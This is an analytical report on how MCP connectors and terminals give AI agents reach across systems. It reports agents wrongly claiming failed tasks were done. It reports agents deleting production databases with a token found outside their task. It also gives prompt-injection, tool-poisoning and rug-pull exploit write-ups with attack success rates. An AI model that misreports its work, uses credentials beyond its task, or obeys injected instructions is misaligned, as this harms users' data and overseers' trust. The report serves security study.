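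Agents also misjudge their own success. Zapier analyzed failed AutomationBench tasks and found that a Claude Opus model had wrongly reported the job as done in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Newer models may do better, but these figures are a good reason not to rely on an agent's final message. In the payments example, the agent could report a repair on the ticket that doesn't work.

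Safety filters can also stop an agent. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.1, the model's filter blocked steps in about 40% of these ordinary office tasks, and another model, Claude Opus 5, took over those steps. The two models together scored 31.4%.

### A screen alone, or a screen with connectors

None of these benchmarks measures how much the connectors contribute, because every agent has them or something similar. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that could only click and type on a computer screen with the same agents after adding MCP tools. Agents with the tools could choose at each step between calling a tool and using the screen. Installing a code editor extension, for example, takes at least four steps on the screen but only one tool call.

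The test has 361 tasks and 158 tools. These are the averages over three runs with a limit of 50 steps:

| Agent's model | Screen only | Screen and MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% |

All five models improved, but the gains were largest for two that were poor at using a screen. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at using one, gained only about three points, though its average number of steps also fell from 24.7 to 20.1. These models are all from 2025, and current ones might gain less if they are much better at using a screen, or more if they are better at choosing tools.

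The comparison may also overstate the tools' benefit. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks, turned 72 working solutions into tools, and added tools from existing servers. Reviewers removed tools that suited only one task, but the rest may still suit the benchmark better than an ordinary connector would suit a user's work.

Tools sometimes made results worse. Qwen2.5-VL took more steps with them (37.2 instead of 30.5), and its success rate fell from 12.3% to 11.7% on the tasks where tools should have helped most. On the other tasks, o3's success rate fell from 17.4% to 16.8%. Those two drops in success are too small to mean much. Jia and colleagues normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, with a limit of 15 steps, its success rate had a larger drop, from 20.5% to 15.5%.

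Even after the drop, the agent scored much higher than the 7.4% it managed with the screen alone. Random variation may account for part of the drop, since shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised the score by 2.2 points. Still, the result suggests that an agent can lose some of the benefit of connectors when it has too many available.

### Why more tools can make an agent worse

Part of that cost is space. A model measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and have nothing to do with access tokens. A tool's name, description and schema might take 300 tokens. An agent with 200 tools then starts with

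200 × 300 = 60,000 tokens

of descriptions before it has read the user's request. That fills 30% of the context of a model that can take in 200,000 tokens, or 6% for one that can take in a million.

The model also has to process the descriptions again each time it produces a tool call. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, 60,000 tokens of tool descriptions would cost $0.48 per call to the model, or $9.60 for a job with 20 calls. Providers usually charge much less for text that repeats from one call to the next, so the real bill would be lower, but the descriptions would still take up space in the context window.

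Agents also have to handle long tool results. In Toolathlon, roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, included an overlong result, such as a web page's full source or every row of a database. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though many of the tasks were logically simple.

A larger context does not help a model choose between similar tools. An agent connected to two email servers and a ticket system might have send_message, send_email and add_reply, with nearly identical descriptions. Bandi and colleagues found that choosing the wrong tool caused 9% of the failures they diagnosed across all models, but only 1.7% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models seem much less prone to this mistake, at least with the 6 to 37 tools in an MCP-Atlas task, but people who leave every connector on may give an agent hundreds.

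### Showing the model less

Hosts can keep all the connectors and show the model only a few tools at a time. With tool search, the host stores the descriptions outside the context and gives the model a tool for searching them. An agent that needs to read a log might search for "cloud logs", receive five descriptions, and call one. If the search tool and the five descriptions take 300 tokens each, the total is 6 × 300 = 1,800 tokens instead of 60,000, or 97% fewer.

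AutomationBench gives agents two tools for reaching its roughly 500 API endpoints, the separate addresses for each kind of request. One tool searches the endpoints by keyword and returns the five best matches, and the other sends a request.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its own tool search cut token use by about 85%. In the company's internal tests with large tool collections, it also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Tool search therefore improved accuracy as well as reducing costs, though the stronger model gained less.

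This approach fails when an agent can't find the tool it needs. For example, a keyword search for "refund" may miss a tool named reverse_charge. Zapier says agents commonly fail because they give up when their first searches for data find nothing, and giving up that early would also hurt an agent searching for tools.

Progressive discovery reveals the tools in stages. The model might first see a list of categories, open "customer records", read the names of the tools there, and load the full description of only one or two. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this by giving four OpenAI models the same 100 MCP-Atlas tasks twice, once with a flat list of tools and once with the same tools arranged by function in their category tree, so that the model could discard whole branches.

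| Model and tools | Flat list | Arranged by function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original tools | 61% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, original tools | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, original tools | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4, original tools | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 extra tools | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 50 extra tools | 54% | 66% |

The largest gain, 12 points, came with 50 extra tools, which supports the idea that organisation matters more as the list grows. But there was no gain with 30 extra tools, and the flat list did slightly better with those 30 than without them. Each point is a single task, so chance could easily move these figures by several points. The extra tools were also random, so they were probably easier to dismiss than the near-duplicates in a real collection. With only the original tools, all four models improved, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

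The third remedy is to let the model write code that calls the tools. Suppose an agent has to find which of 400 customers have no currency on record. With ordinary calls, each customer's record enters the context. The model can instead write a short program that fetches all 400 records, checks the currency field and prints only the names of customers who have none. The records stay in the environment where the program runs.

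Calling tools from code also avoids having the model copy data between systems. When an agent uses ordinary calls to move a meeting transcript from a file store to a sales system, the transcript enters the context as a result, and the model must write it all out again as an argument. A program can pass the transcript directly. In an example Anthropic's engineers published in November 2025, an agent that loaded only the tool definitions it needed and called the tools from code used 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000, a 98.7% reduction. This is a single favourable example, and a job with three tools and short results would save few tokens.

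Code has its own risks. The host needs a secure place to run it, and a mistake in a loop can affect all 400 customers before the model reads any results. An agent making one call at a time might have noticed the mistake by the second call.

### What the tests leave out

These benchmarks mostly leave out live permissions. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tests whether agents can navigate 527 tools. To build it, researchers started with 5,588 server configurations, removed those that needed a key, and ended up with 70 servers. Excluding servers that need keys makes the test easy to repeat, but it also leaves out most of the private systems that make an agent useful at work. Agents in Toolathlon have accounts, but the researchers set them up in advance with what each task requires. In a company, an agent may find halfway through a job that its token doesn't cover the next step.

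Goals in these benchmarks are also clearer than in most offices. Every MCP-Atlas task has one correct outcome. Toolathlon's instructions are deliberately vague, but the agent can always work out the intended meaning from the data. In an office, a request like "sort out the slow checkout" may have no single right answer until someone decides how much spending or disruption is acceptable.

In AutomationBench the agent works alone and can't ask questions. Real colleagues can explain which Meridian is meant and catch a wrong figure before it goes out, but they also edit the same records during the job or disagree about the policy. The scores may therefore understate what an agent can do with a person's help and overstate what it can do unattended in a system other people are using.

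Finally, nothing an agent does in these tests is permanent, because each run starts from a fresh copy of the simulated company or the software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 51.9% of Toolathlon's tasks in at least one of three attempts, but each attempt had a clean start. In a real company, a second attempt would start with whatever the first left behind, such as wrong grades or emails already sent.

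## Would a coding agent have the same reach without the protocol?

An agent can work across several systems without MCP. The agents in AutomationBench called the applications' APIs directly, and coding agents had terminals before the protocol existed. If a terminal already gives an agent access to the same systems, switching off every connector would barely change its action space.

### What a terminal already reaches

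A coding agent runs terminal commands under the user's account through a single built-in tool. Many services publish a command-line program, or CLI, such as GitHub's gh and Amazon's aws. When developers log in to one of these programs, a credential usually stays on the machine, so the agent can run the program without logging in again. If a service has no CLI, an agent with a key can call the service's API directly using curl, a standard program for sending web requests.

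The agent could have done the whole payments repair this way. It could have fetched the ticket with curl, read the logs with the cloud provider's program, looked up the customer with psql (the command-line program for Postgres databases) and opened the pull request with gh. To test the repair, it could have written a short script to fill in the shop's payment form. A browser tool covers much of what remains, because it can operate any service the user has logged in to through a web page.

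Most official MCP servers also add little of their own. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) traced the code of 114 servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the web API that the service already offered to programmers. Of the 87 that relied on it wholly, 92% only passed the model's arguments to the API and returned the answer. Forty-one of the servers' tools ran the service's own command-line program. An agent with a terminal and the right credentials could have made the same requests itself.

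| | Terminal | Browser tool | Connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Services with an API or a command-line program | Services with a web page | Services with an MCP server |
| Source of its authority | Logins and keys stored on the machine | Accounts logged in to in that browser | A token or key held for that server |
| Limits on its actions | The credential's rights | The account's rights and what the pages offer | The credential's rights and the server's list of tools |
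| Who can easily set it up | Developers | Most people | Most people, if the service is in their app's directory |

### Connectors or the command line

Developers have argued about this since 2025. Zechner (2025) wrote that "a lot of MCPs could have been CLI invocations" and cited GitHub's server, which reimplements what gh already does. Zechner thinks agents often get much worse results with the server, partly because many servers offer dozens of tools or fill the context with unnecessary output. In a Hacker News thread started by ejholmes, the user aaurelions went further and argued that a model with a terminal needs nothing else, because it can look up any unfamiliar command in the program's help text.

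By March 2026 online opinion had swung towards the command line, according to chrlschn.dev's *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026), a defence of the protocol by a developer at the software company Motion. The developer had been a sceptic, and Motion had skipped MCP and written its own small wrappers around other companies' APIs. The developer concedes that agents can use git, curl and aws without any description, because models have seen many examples of them in training, and recommends always preferring these programs to a connector. The developer also sees little point in a local MCP server when a simple command-line program would do.

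The advantage disappears with a program the model has never seen. To use a company's in-house tool, the agent has to read the help text for each command, which gives it much the same information as an MCP schema would. Gospodarczyk (2026), in *I was wrong about MCPs*, illustrates the difference between a raw API and an MCP server with an email service that the agent can reach through either, with the same rights. When the agent calls the raw API and leaves out a mailing list's identifier, it receives an error that names only the missing field, and gets stuck. The MCP server's error also includes an instruction to call list_audiences to find the identifier, so the agent recovers and finishes the job.

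Gospodarczyk concludes that the two sides are talking about different uses: the command line suits one person with a terminal, and MCP suits remote work and services with many users. Nick Cooper of OpenAI took a similar line at a developers' conference in 2026. "You clearly want both," Cooper said, as reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*

Both sides agree that a developer's agent can access GitHub without a connector. Much of the dispute is about overhead and convenience. For instance, the complaint that tools crowd the context has lost some of its force now that hosts can search for tools or call them from code.

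### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on.

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. To fix this, it tried to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains through Railway's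 command-line program. The agent used it in a curl command that sent Railway's API one instruction, volumeDelete. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

Later retellings have muddled the details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* refers to "Railway's API for AI agents", which suggests the agent went through Railway's MCP server. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on both points. The agent took a Railway token from the user's machine and, without using a connector, called an older address of the general API, the same interface that automated deployment scripts use.

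The two accounts differ over the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that this one covered the whole account. He admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. In both accounts, a token created for changing domain names could delete a database, and the person who had stored it didn't know that.

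PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Railway's dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company extended this delay to its API. That change is more useful than a rule about connectors because it protects the data however the deletion request is sent.

### The wrong database, July 2026

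Three months later a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had connected the agent directly to the Supabase database and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure by itself.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier changes in a second, disposable database, called a shadow database. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent ran the command prisma migrate diff and gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database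 and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files.

The site lost all 22 tables, including its user records, reviews and nearly 130 listings. Two tables did not come back even empty, because the old files didn't mention them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was to blame. Antipov says backups saved only part of the data, while according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. That entry dates the event to 28 July. One report it collects gives early August, which must be wrong because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

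Antipov doesn't mention a connector. The developer may have had one switched on, but the destructive command didn't need it. Prisma runs from the terminal and takes the database's address as plain text, normally with the password included.

Madden, who writes for Prisma, blames tools more than agents in cases like this. Many database programs are designed for people who know what they are doing, and when such a program blocks a dangerous step, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to finish its job may simply use that option. Prisma has a new version to promote, which has no shadow database, but Madden also admits that no redesigned tool can stop a program with the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command those credentials allow.

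Fortune (2026) described another case, in which Claude Code destroyed the live site of the engineer Alexey Grigorev, including a database with years of course records. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to treat the real system as safe to delete. Public cases can't show whether terminals cause more losses than connectors, since every coding agent has a terminal and people post about disasters far more than about uneventful days. But PocketOS and the July case do show that an agent can reach and destroy a production system without MCP.

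### What connectors add

The protocol's maintainers accept this. A post about tool annotations on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog says that any agent with unrestricted use of a terminal is "one injected instruction away from exfiltration" (data theft), whether the terminal came through MCP or was built into the host. According to the post, MCP's contribution is "the ease of assembling the chain", because people often enable tools from different servers side by side.

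Connectors may save a developer little work. Someone who works with GitHub, a cloud provider and a Postgres database has probably already installed and logged in to the command-line program for each. Connectors save more work with the ticket system, the sales records and the company's chat, where the alternative is to create a key, find the documentation and hope that the agent can follow it. Vendors are also making the difference between connectors and command-line programs harder to see. A single Railway command now installs the company's command-line program, its MCP server and written instructions for the agent. In Railway's sample session, the agent creates a project through an MCP tool and then deploys the app from the terminal.

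People who never open a terminal gain much more from the protocol than developers do. One commenter in the Hacker News thread found the case against MCP persuasive for developers but thought connectors made far more sense in chat apps, for people without technical training. Another wondered whether ChatGPT would let its users run command-line programs from a phone. Some office products do run code behind the scenes, but a recruiter's computer is unlikely to have a stored login for the applicant database's API. A connector supplies both the login and the commands, and without it the recruiter's agent would have only a browser.

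Something similar holds for agents that run in the cloud. Chrlschn.dev's example is an agent running on GitHub's temporary machines, each of which lasts for only one job. Installing and logging in to a set of programs on each new machine would be a nuisance, whereas a remote MCP server needs only an address and a token.

It is less clear that connectors make access last longer. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) announced that coding agents could check a live Supabase project on a schedule for error spikes, slow queries and security problems. One of the new connector tools searches the project's logs, so an agent may keep using that access for months after someone sets up the schedule. But a timer and a script could always do this from a terminal, and the PocketOS token was long-lived too. Access lasts because the credential stays valid and something keeps starting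 the agent. The connector makes that arrangement easier to set up, and the vendor's announcement makes people more likely to think of it.

### How connectors can narrow access

A terminal accepts any command, but a connector offers only a list of operations, which can be much shorter than what the service allows. Cooper gives the example of email. The obvious functions are sending, receiving and listing messages, but a full interface also includes drafts, labels, folders and contacts, and soon grows to hundreds of operations. Whoever builds an MCP server has to decide which of these operations to give an agent.

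Mastouri and colleagues measured the result of those decisions. They took 42 official servers whose services publish a complete, machine-readable list of API operations, and calculated for each one

coverage = operations with at least one matching tool ÷ all operations in the API

The median was 19% and the mean 32%. Coverage fell steeply with size. The median was 68% for APIs with up to 25 operations and only 6% for those with more than 300, and just five servers covered everything. Slack's API had over 200 methods and its server eight tools. The omissions were not random either, as the totals for all 42 services show:

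| Type of operation | Number in the APIs | Share with a matching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | 3,418 | 19.4% |
| Creating or changing data | 2,679 | 10.9% |
| Deleting data | 867 | 6.6% |

Operations that manage logins and permissions were even rarer, with coverage averaging about 5% per service. An agent confined to these servers could delete very little and could rarely grant itself new rights. In the PocketOS case, an agent limited to a server without a volumeDelete tool could not have made the deletion request, whatever the token allowed.

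The 19% is based on a list of servers from July 2025, when GitHub's had 51 tools; it now has more than 90. A language model did most of the matching and found 84% of the correct matches in a sample that the researchers had checked by hand, so true coverage was probably a little higher. The larger problem is that counting operations doesn't measure how much a tool can do. A tool that runs any database query may match no operation in the web API, yet it can read or erase every table. Gospodarczyk describes a personal assistant called Kody whose MCP server has only two tools, search and execute. The execute tool runs whatever code the model writes, with access to the user's email, storage and other connected services.

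Users cannot always shorten the list of tools. Of the 87 servers that relied wholly on a web API, only 26% had a setting for turning off individual tools. The host can still refuse particular calls. Each call specifies its tool and arguments in a standard form, so it is easier to filter and record than a line of terminal commands that may start other programs.

Several defenders of MCP value its handling of logins more than its list of tools. Sean Lynch, in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that the protocol's real value over the command line is that it keeps the login process out of the agent's context, and suggested that an ideal version might do nothing else. Chrlschn.dev applies the idea to companies. If a central MCP server holds the keys to other services, developers log in to that server and never hold the keys themselves. The company can then cut off someone who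 leaves by revoking one token, and can see in a single log which tools the agents use.

Railway makes the same case for its own server. Users log in through the browser, choose which projects the agent may reach, and get a short-lived token, with no key left on the disk. Abdelwahab claims that an agent limited to a fixed set of tools cannot go rogue, but this is too strong because the agent can still misuse a permitted tool. Some of the separation has also proved inconvenient. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that connects agents to the MCP server using the login already stored for the command-line program.

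All these limits hold only if the agent can't reach the service another way. Suppose a developer pastes an API key into a configuration file so that an MCP server can use it, as nearly half of the 87 servers require. The server may cover only 19% of the service's operations, but the key isn't restricted to those. If the agent also has a terminal, it can read the file and call the other 81% with curl. Something close to this happened at PocketOS, where the agent found a key and called the API directly. A connector narrows an agent's access only when it replaces the terminal, and most coding agents have both.

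### How much of the reach is due to MCP

On a developer's own machine, the protocol adds little to what a coding agent could do in principle, because the terminal, network connection and stored credentials already give the agent very wide reach. MCP has more effect on what the agent does in practice, since the agent is more likely to succeed with an unfamiliar service when it has tool descriptions and useful error messages.

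The protocol accounts for a far larger share of an agent's reach when someone is using a chat app. Connectors supply nearly all of that agent's access to company systems, apart from what it can reach through a browser tool, and central management can extend that access to thousands of people who would never have created an API key. Some of this would probably have happened anyway. ChatGPT had plugins before MCP existed, and AI companies would have kept building integrations one product at a time, with more gaps between them.

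Removing connectors would confine the recruiter's agent quite well, but it would do little to confine the developer's, which would still have a terminal and any keys stored on the disk.

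## What can go wrong when one session joins several systems?

No one attacked the agents that wiped databases at PocketOS and in the July case. Joining systems adds another danger, because text from one system can steer what the agent does in another. In the payments example, the customer who wrote the complaint has no access to the shop's database, but the agent reads both the complaint and the database. If the complaint contained a prompt injection and the model obeyed it, the customer could use the agent to look up other people's records.

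The danger depends on which tools are available together. The Model Context Protocol blog explained in March 2026 that a tool such as search_emails is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and that the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server".

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

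- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have supplied
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker plants a prompt injection where the agent will read it. If the model obeys, it fetches the private data and sends it out. This kind of theft fails if the agent can't read content an attacker can plant, can't access private data, or can't send data out.

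The third capability, sending data out, is the easiest to overlook. Email is an obvious route, but an agent can also leak stolen text by posting a comment on a public ticket or by loading an image from a web address that contains the text.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found this weakness since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route out. That remedy depends on one company controlling the whole product. When a user combines connectors from different makers, no single maker controls every route.

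The number of possible routes grows quickly. Suppose a session has 5 tools that read private data, 3 that bring in outside text and 4 that can send something out. A leak needs one of each, so there are

5 × 3 × 4 = 60

possible paths. A fifth sending tool raises the total to 5 × 3 × 5 = 75, so one approval adds 15 paths. Removing one of the private-data tools from the original set would leave 48 paths, and removing all four sending tools would leave none.

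This count mainly shows how soon the combinations outnumber what a person could review. It is not a probability, since many of the 60 combinations may be useless in practice and an attacker needs only one that works. One tool can also have several roles. An email connector reads private messages, brings in text from strangers and sends replies, so it can complete the trifecta alone.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg that marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. A session is at risk if it has both red and blue tools. One of each is enough for an attacker who wants to delete a database, because that requires neither private data nor a way to send it out.

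### GitHub, May 2025

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a theft through GitHub's official MCP server, connected to Claude Desktop running Claude Opus 4. The test user owned several private repositories and one public repository, where anyone could file an issue (a bug report or request). The user asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues, one of which contained a prompt injection.

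Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) recounts that the agent then read the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

A single connector supplied all three capabilities here. The server did what the agent asked, using access the user had granted, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem in the server's code. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default. A user who noticed the odd request could stop the attack by refusing it, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

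GitHub later added several protections. In August 2025, its hosted server began scanning calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens and blocking any it found unless the user chose to proceed. GitHub (2025) acknowledged that scanning would not stop leaks of other data, so it would not have protected the salary. In December, the server began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them, but instructions in visible text still reach the model.

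The December release also included an optional "lockdown mode", which GitHub (2025) designed for public repositories. It hides issues and comments written by people without permission to change the code from the agent. That would have blocked the stranger's issue, but it also stops the agent from reading ordinary users' bug reports, which are often the reason for connecting it.

### Supabase, summer 2025

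The firm General Analysis published a similar demonstration with Supabase's MCP server and the coding agent Cursor. A single database held both private data and support tickets written by customers. According to Willison (2025), the developer in this scenario asked the agent to list the latest tickets, and the agent's elevated access bypassed the usual rules about who could see which rows. Instructions in one ticket led the agent to read private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see.

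In this case, the data left through an ordinary write to the same database. This required no email or web request, so a reviewer who looked only for tools that "send" things would have found none.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that the weakness lay in how language models use tools, regardless of the protocol. The company had introduced a read-only mode and settings to limit the server to one project or turn off groups of tools. It had also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and Supabase advised developers never to connect agents to production data.

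Read-only mode, which the server's documentation now recommends as the default, blocks the route used in the demonstration. But if the same session has an email connector, the agent can still read the private data through Supabase and send it by email. The advice about production data is also harder to follow now that Supabase promotes having coding agents run scheduled checks on live projects.

### The effect of adding servers

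Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured how well attacks work as a session connects to more servers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with servers for files, code, a database and Slack, plus a hostile server they built. The attacker controlled one server in each configuration.

| Servers in the session | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that spread to other servers' operations |
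|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The trend matches what the trifecta predicts, since each extra server gives the attacker more to steal and more ways to send it out. The exact figures deserve less confidence. The one-server rate is identical to the study's overall rate for instructions planted in data, so the first row may come from a different mix of attacks than the others. The models are also old, and an attacker who controls a whole server can do more than a stranger who files an issue.

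The same study compared MCP with direct function calls to equivalent tools. Instructions planted in data succeeded in 47.8% of attempts with MCP and 31.2% without it. A gap this large is hard to explain, because the tool's output reaches the model's context either way. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to the protocol's design, including its failure to record which server a piece of text came from. Until someone repeats the comparison with current models, the result is weak evidence against MCP.

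### How far newer models resist

In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, keeping the rest of the system fixed. Their test has 16 servers, 75 tools and 25 types of attack, each in five versions. They ran each model against every version three times, for a total of 3,375 trials.

On average, 64.4% of attacks succeeded. That number says less about models than it seems to, because some attacks never pass through the model at all. For instance, redirecting the network connection worked against all nine. Instructions hidden in files are closer to the GitHub and Supabase cases, and there the models differed enormously:

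| Model | All 25 types of attack | Instructions hidden in files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 74.1% | 93.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.6% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 followed the hidden instructions every time, while the older GPT-4.1 never did, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. But each figure in the last column comes from only 15 trials of five related scenarios, and another language model judged the results. When Birhan and colleagues had a second model judge the same kind of trials, the two judges agreed on 84.2% of them.

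*Beyond the Payload* (2026) also found a gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it tested coding agents on repositories containing planted instructions. Attacks succeeded most often against Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and least often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The user's request also mattered. Agents that had to run a project's tests, one of the most routine jobs for a coding agent, were the most vulnerable and the least likely to warn the user.

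Other results show clear progress. *Divide and Inject* (2026) studied injections that an attacker splits into fragments, and compared three generations of OpenAI models:

| Model | Email | GitHub | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 40.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna did far better than its predecessors, but more than a third of the attacks in email still succeeded against it. A company that had tested it only in Slack would have concluded that it was immune. Because resistance varies so much with the setting, a good score on one test is weak evidence that adding another connector is safe.

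### Misleading descriptions

A server's developer can also be the attacker. In tool poisoning, the developer hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model may read before it calls any tool.

*MCPTox* (August 2025) tested poisoned descriptions alongside tools from more than 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. A year later, Birhan and colleagues found an average success rate of 26.7%, with no successes against GPT-5.5 and a rate of 66.7% against the small Llama 3.2. The two studies used different attacks, so comparing their averages doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

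Impersonation was much harder for the models to resist. In the same tests by Birhan and colleagues, a server with a name resembling a legitimate one fooled them in 94.8% of trials. A model that sees only names and descriptions has little evidence of who runs a server.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines attacks on WebMCP, a related scheme through which web pages offer tools to agents. One attack, which relied on a misleading description, succeeded 74% of the time against two older models and 59% against three newer ones. Two others required only that the attacker's tool be present, and they still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against the newer models. A better model can learn to distrust suspicious wording, but that doesn't help when the description looks normal.

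### Servers that change after approval

A server may work normally until people trust it and then become malicious, which security researchers call a "rug pull". In *COPEX*, such attacks succeeded in 56.3% of trials on average. They failed in every trial with the two Claude models but succeeded in 53.3% of trials with GPT-5.5 and 93.3% with Llama 3.2.

Ordinary changes to MCP servers are so common that a hostile one would be hard to notice. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official MCP registry in August 2026 and found 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changes to their descriptions, software packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed.

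Most of those servers had only reworded a description, but 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves. However, neither the registry nor the user's client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't alert people who have already installed the server.

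The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether a tool's behavior has changed. Approval can go out of date quickly, since among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no overt tool poisoning, which suggests a rate below 0.03%. The scanner looked for known patterns, so it would miss well-disguised instructions. Exposure to the network without proper protection was much more common, affecting about 6.8% of servers after correction for false alarms.

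Poisoned servers are rare but easy to make. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes working examples of 12 kinds of malicious server. All of them took little effort to make, and existing scanners did not protect sufficiently against them. Checking a server's popularity doesn't help users much either, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code.

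### How often attacks happen

A demonstration proves that an attack can work, and a controlled study measures how often it works once the attacker has put the text or the hostile server in place. Neither shows how often such attacks happen to real users. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), another study of attacks through MCP, adds that in practice a person who reviews sensitive calls may stop attacks that succeed in a test.

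The best data on how common prompt injection is come from Nakibly and Babo (2026), *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from the summer of 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 2,281 items with hidden text directed at AI. About two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks.

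The 43 attacks amount to one in 3.3 million items, so an agent that read 10,000 random items a year would meet one about every 330 years. But attackers don't choose targets at random. Nineteen of the attacks targeted repositories belonging to six technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and 24 addressed a particular kind of agent that the project itself ran. The most common aim was to steal secrets such as access tokens. An agent that sorts new issues for a famous project therefore faces a much higher risk than average.

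The count also leaves out instructions written in plain view and attacks through email, web pages and private systems. It shows no clear growth. The complete records for June to September contain 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in successive months, and a single account posted 11 of the 15 in June. In November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed.

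Nakibly and Babo then tried all 43 on five recent models with simulated tools. Four models never followed the planted instructions, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, did so in 8 cases (19%). Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 cases, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task undone. The test covered only each model's first response, so it could have missed attacks that unfold over several steps.

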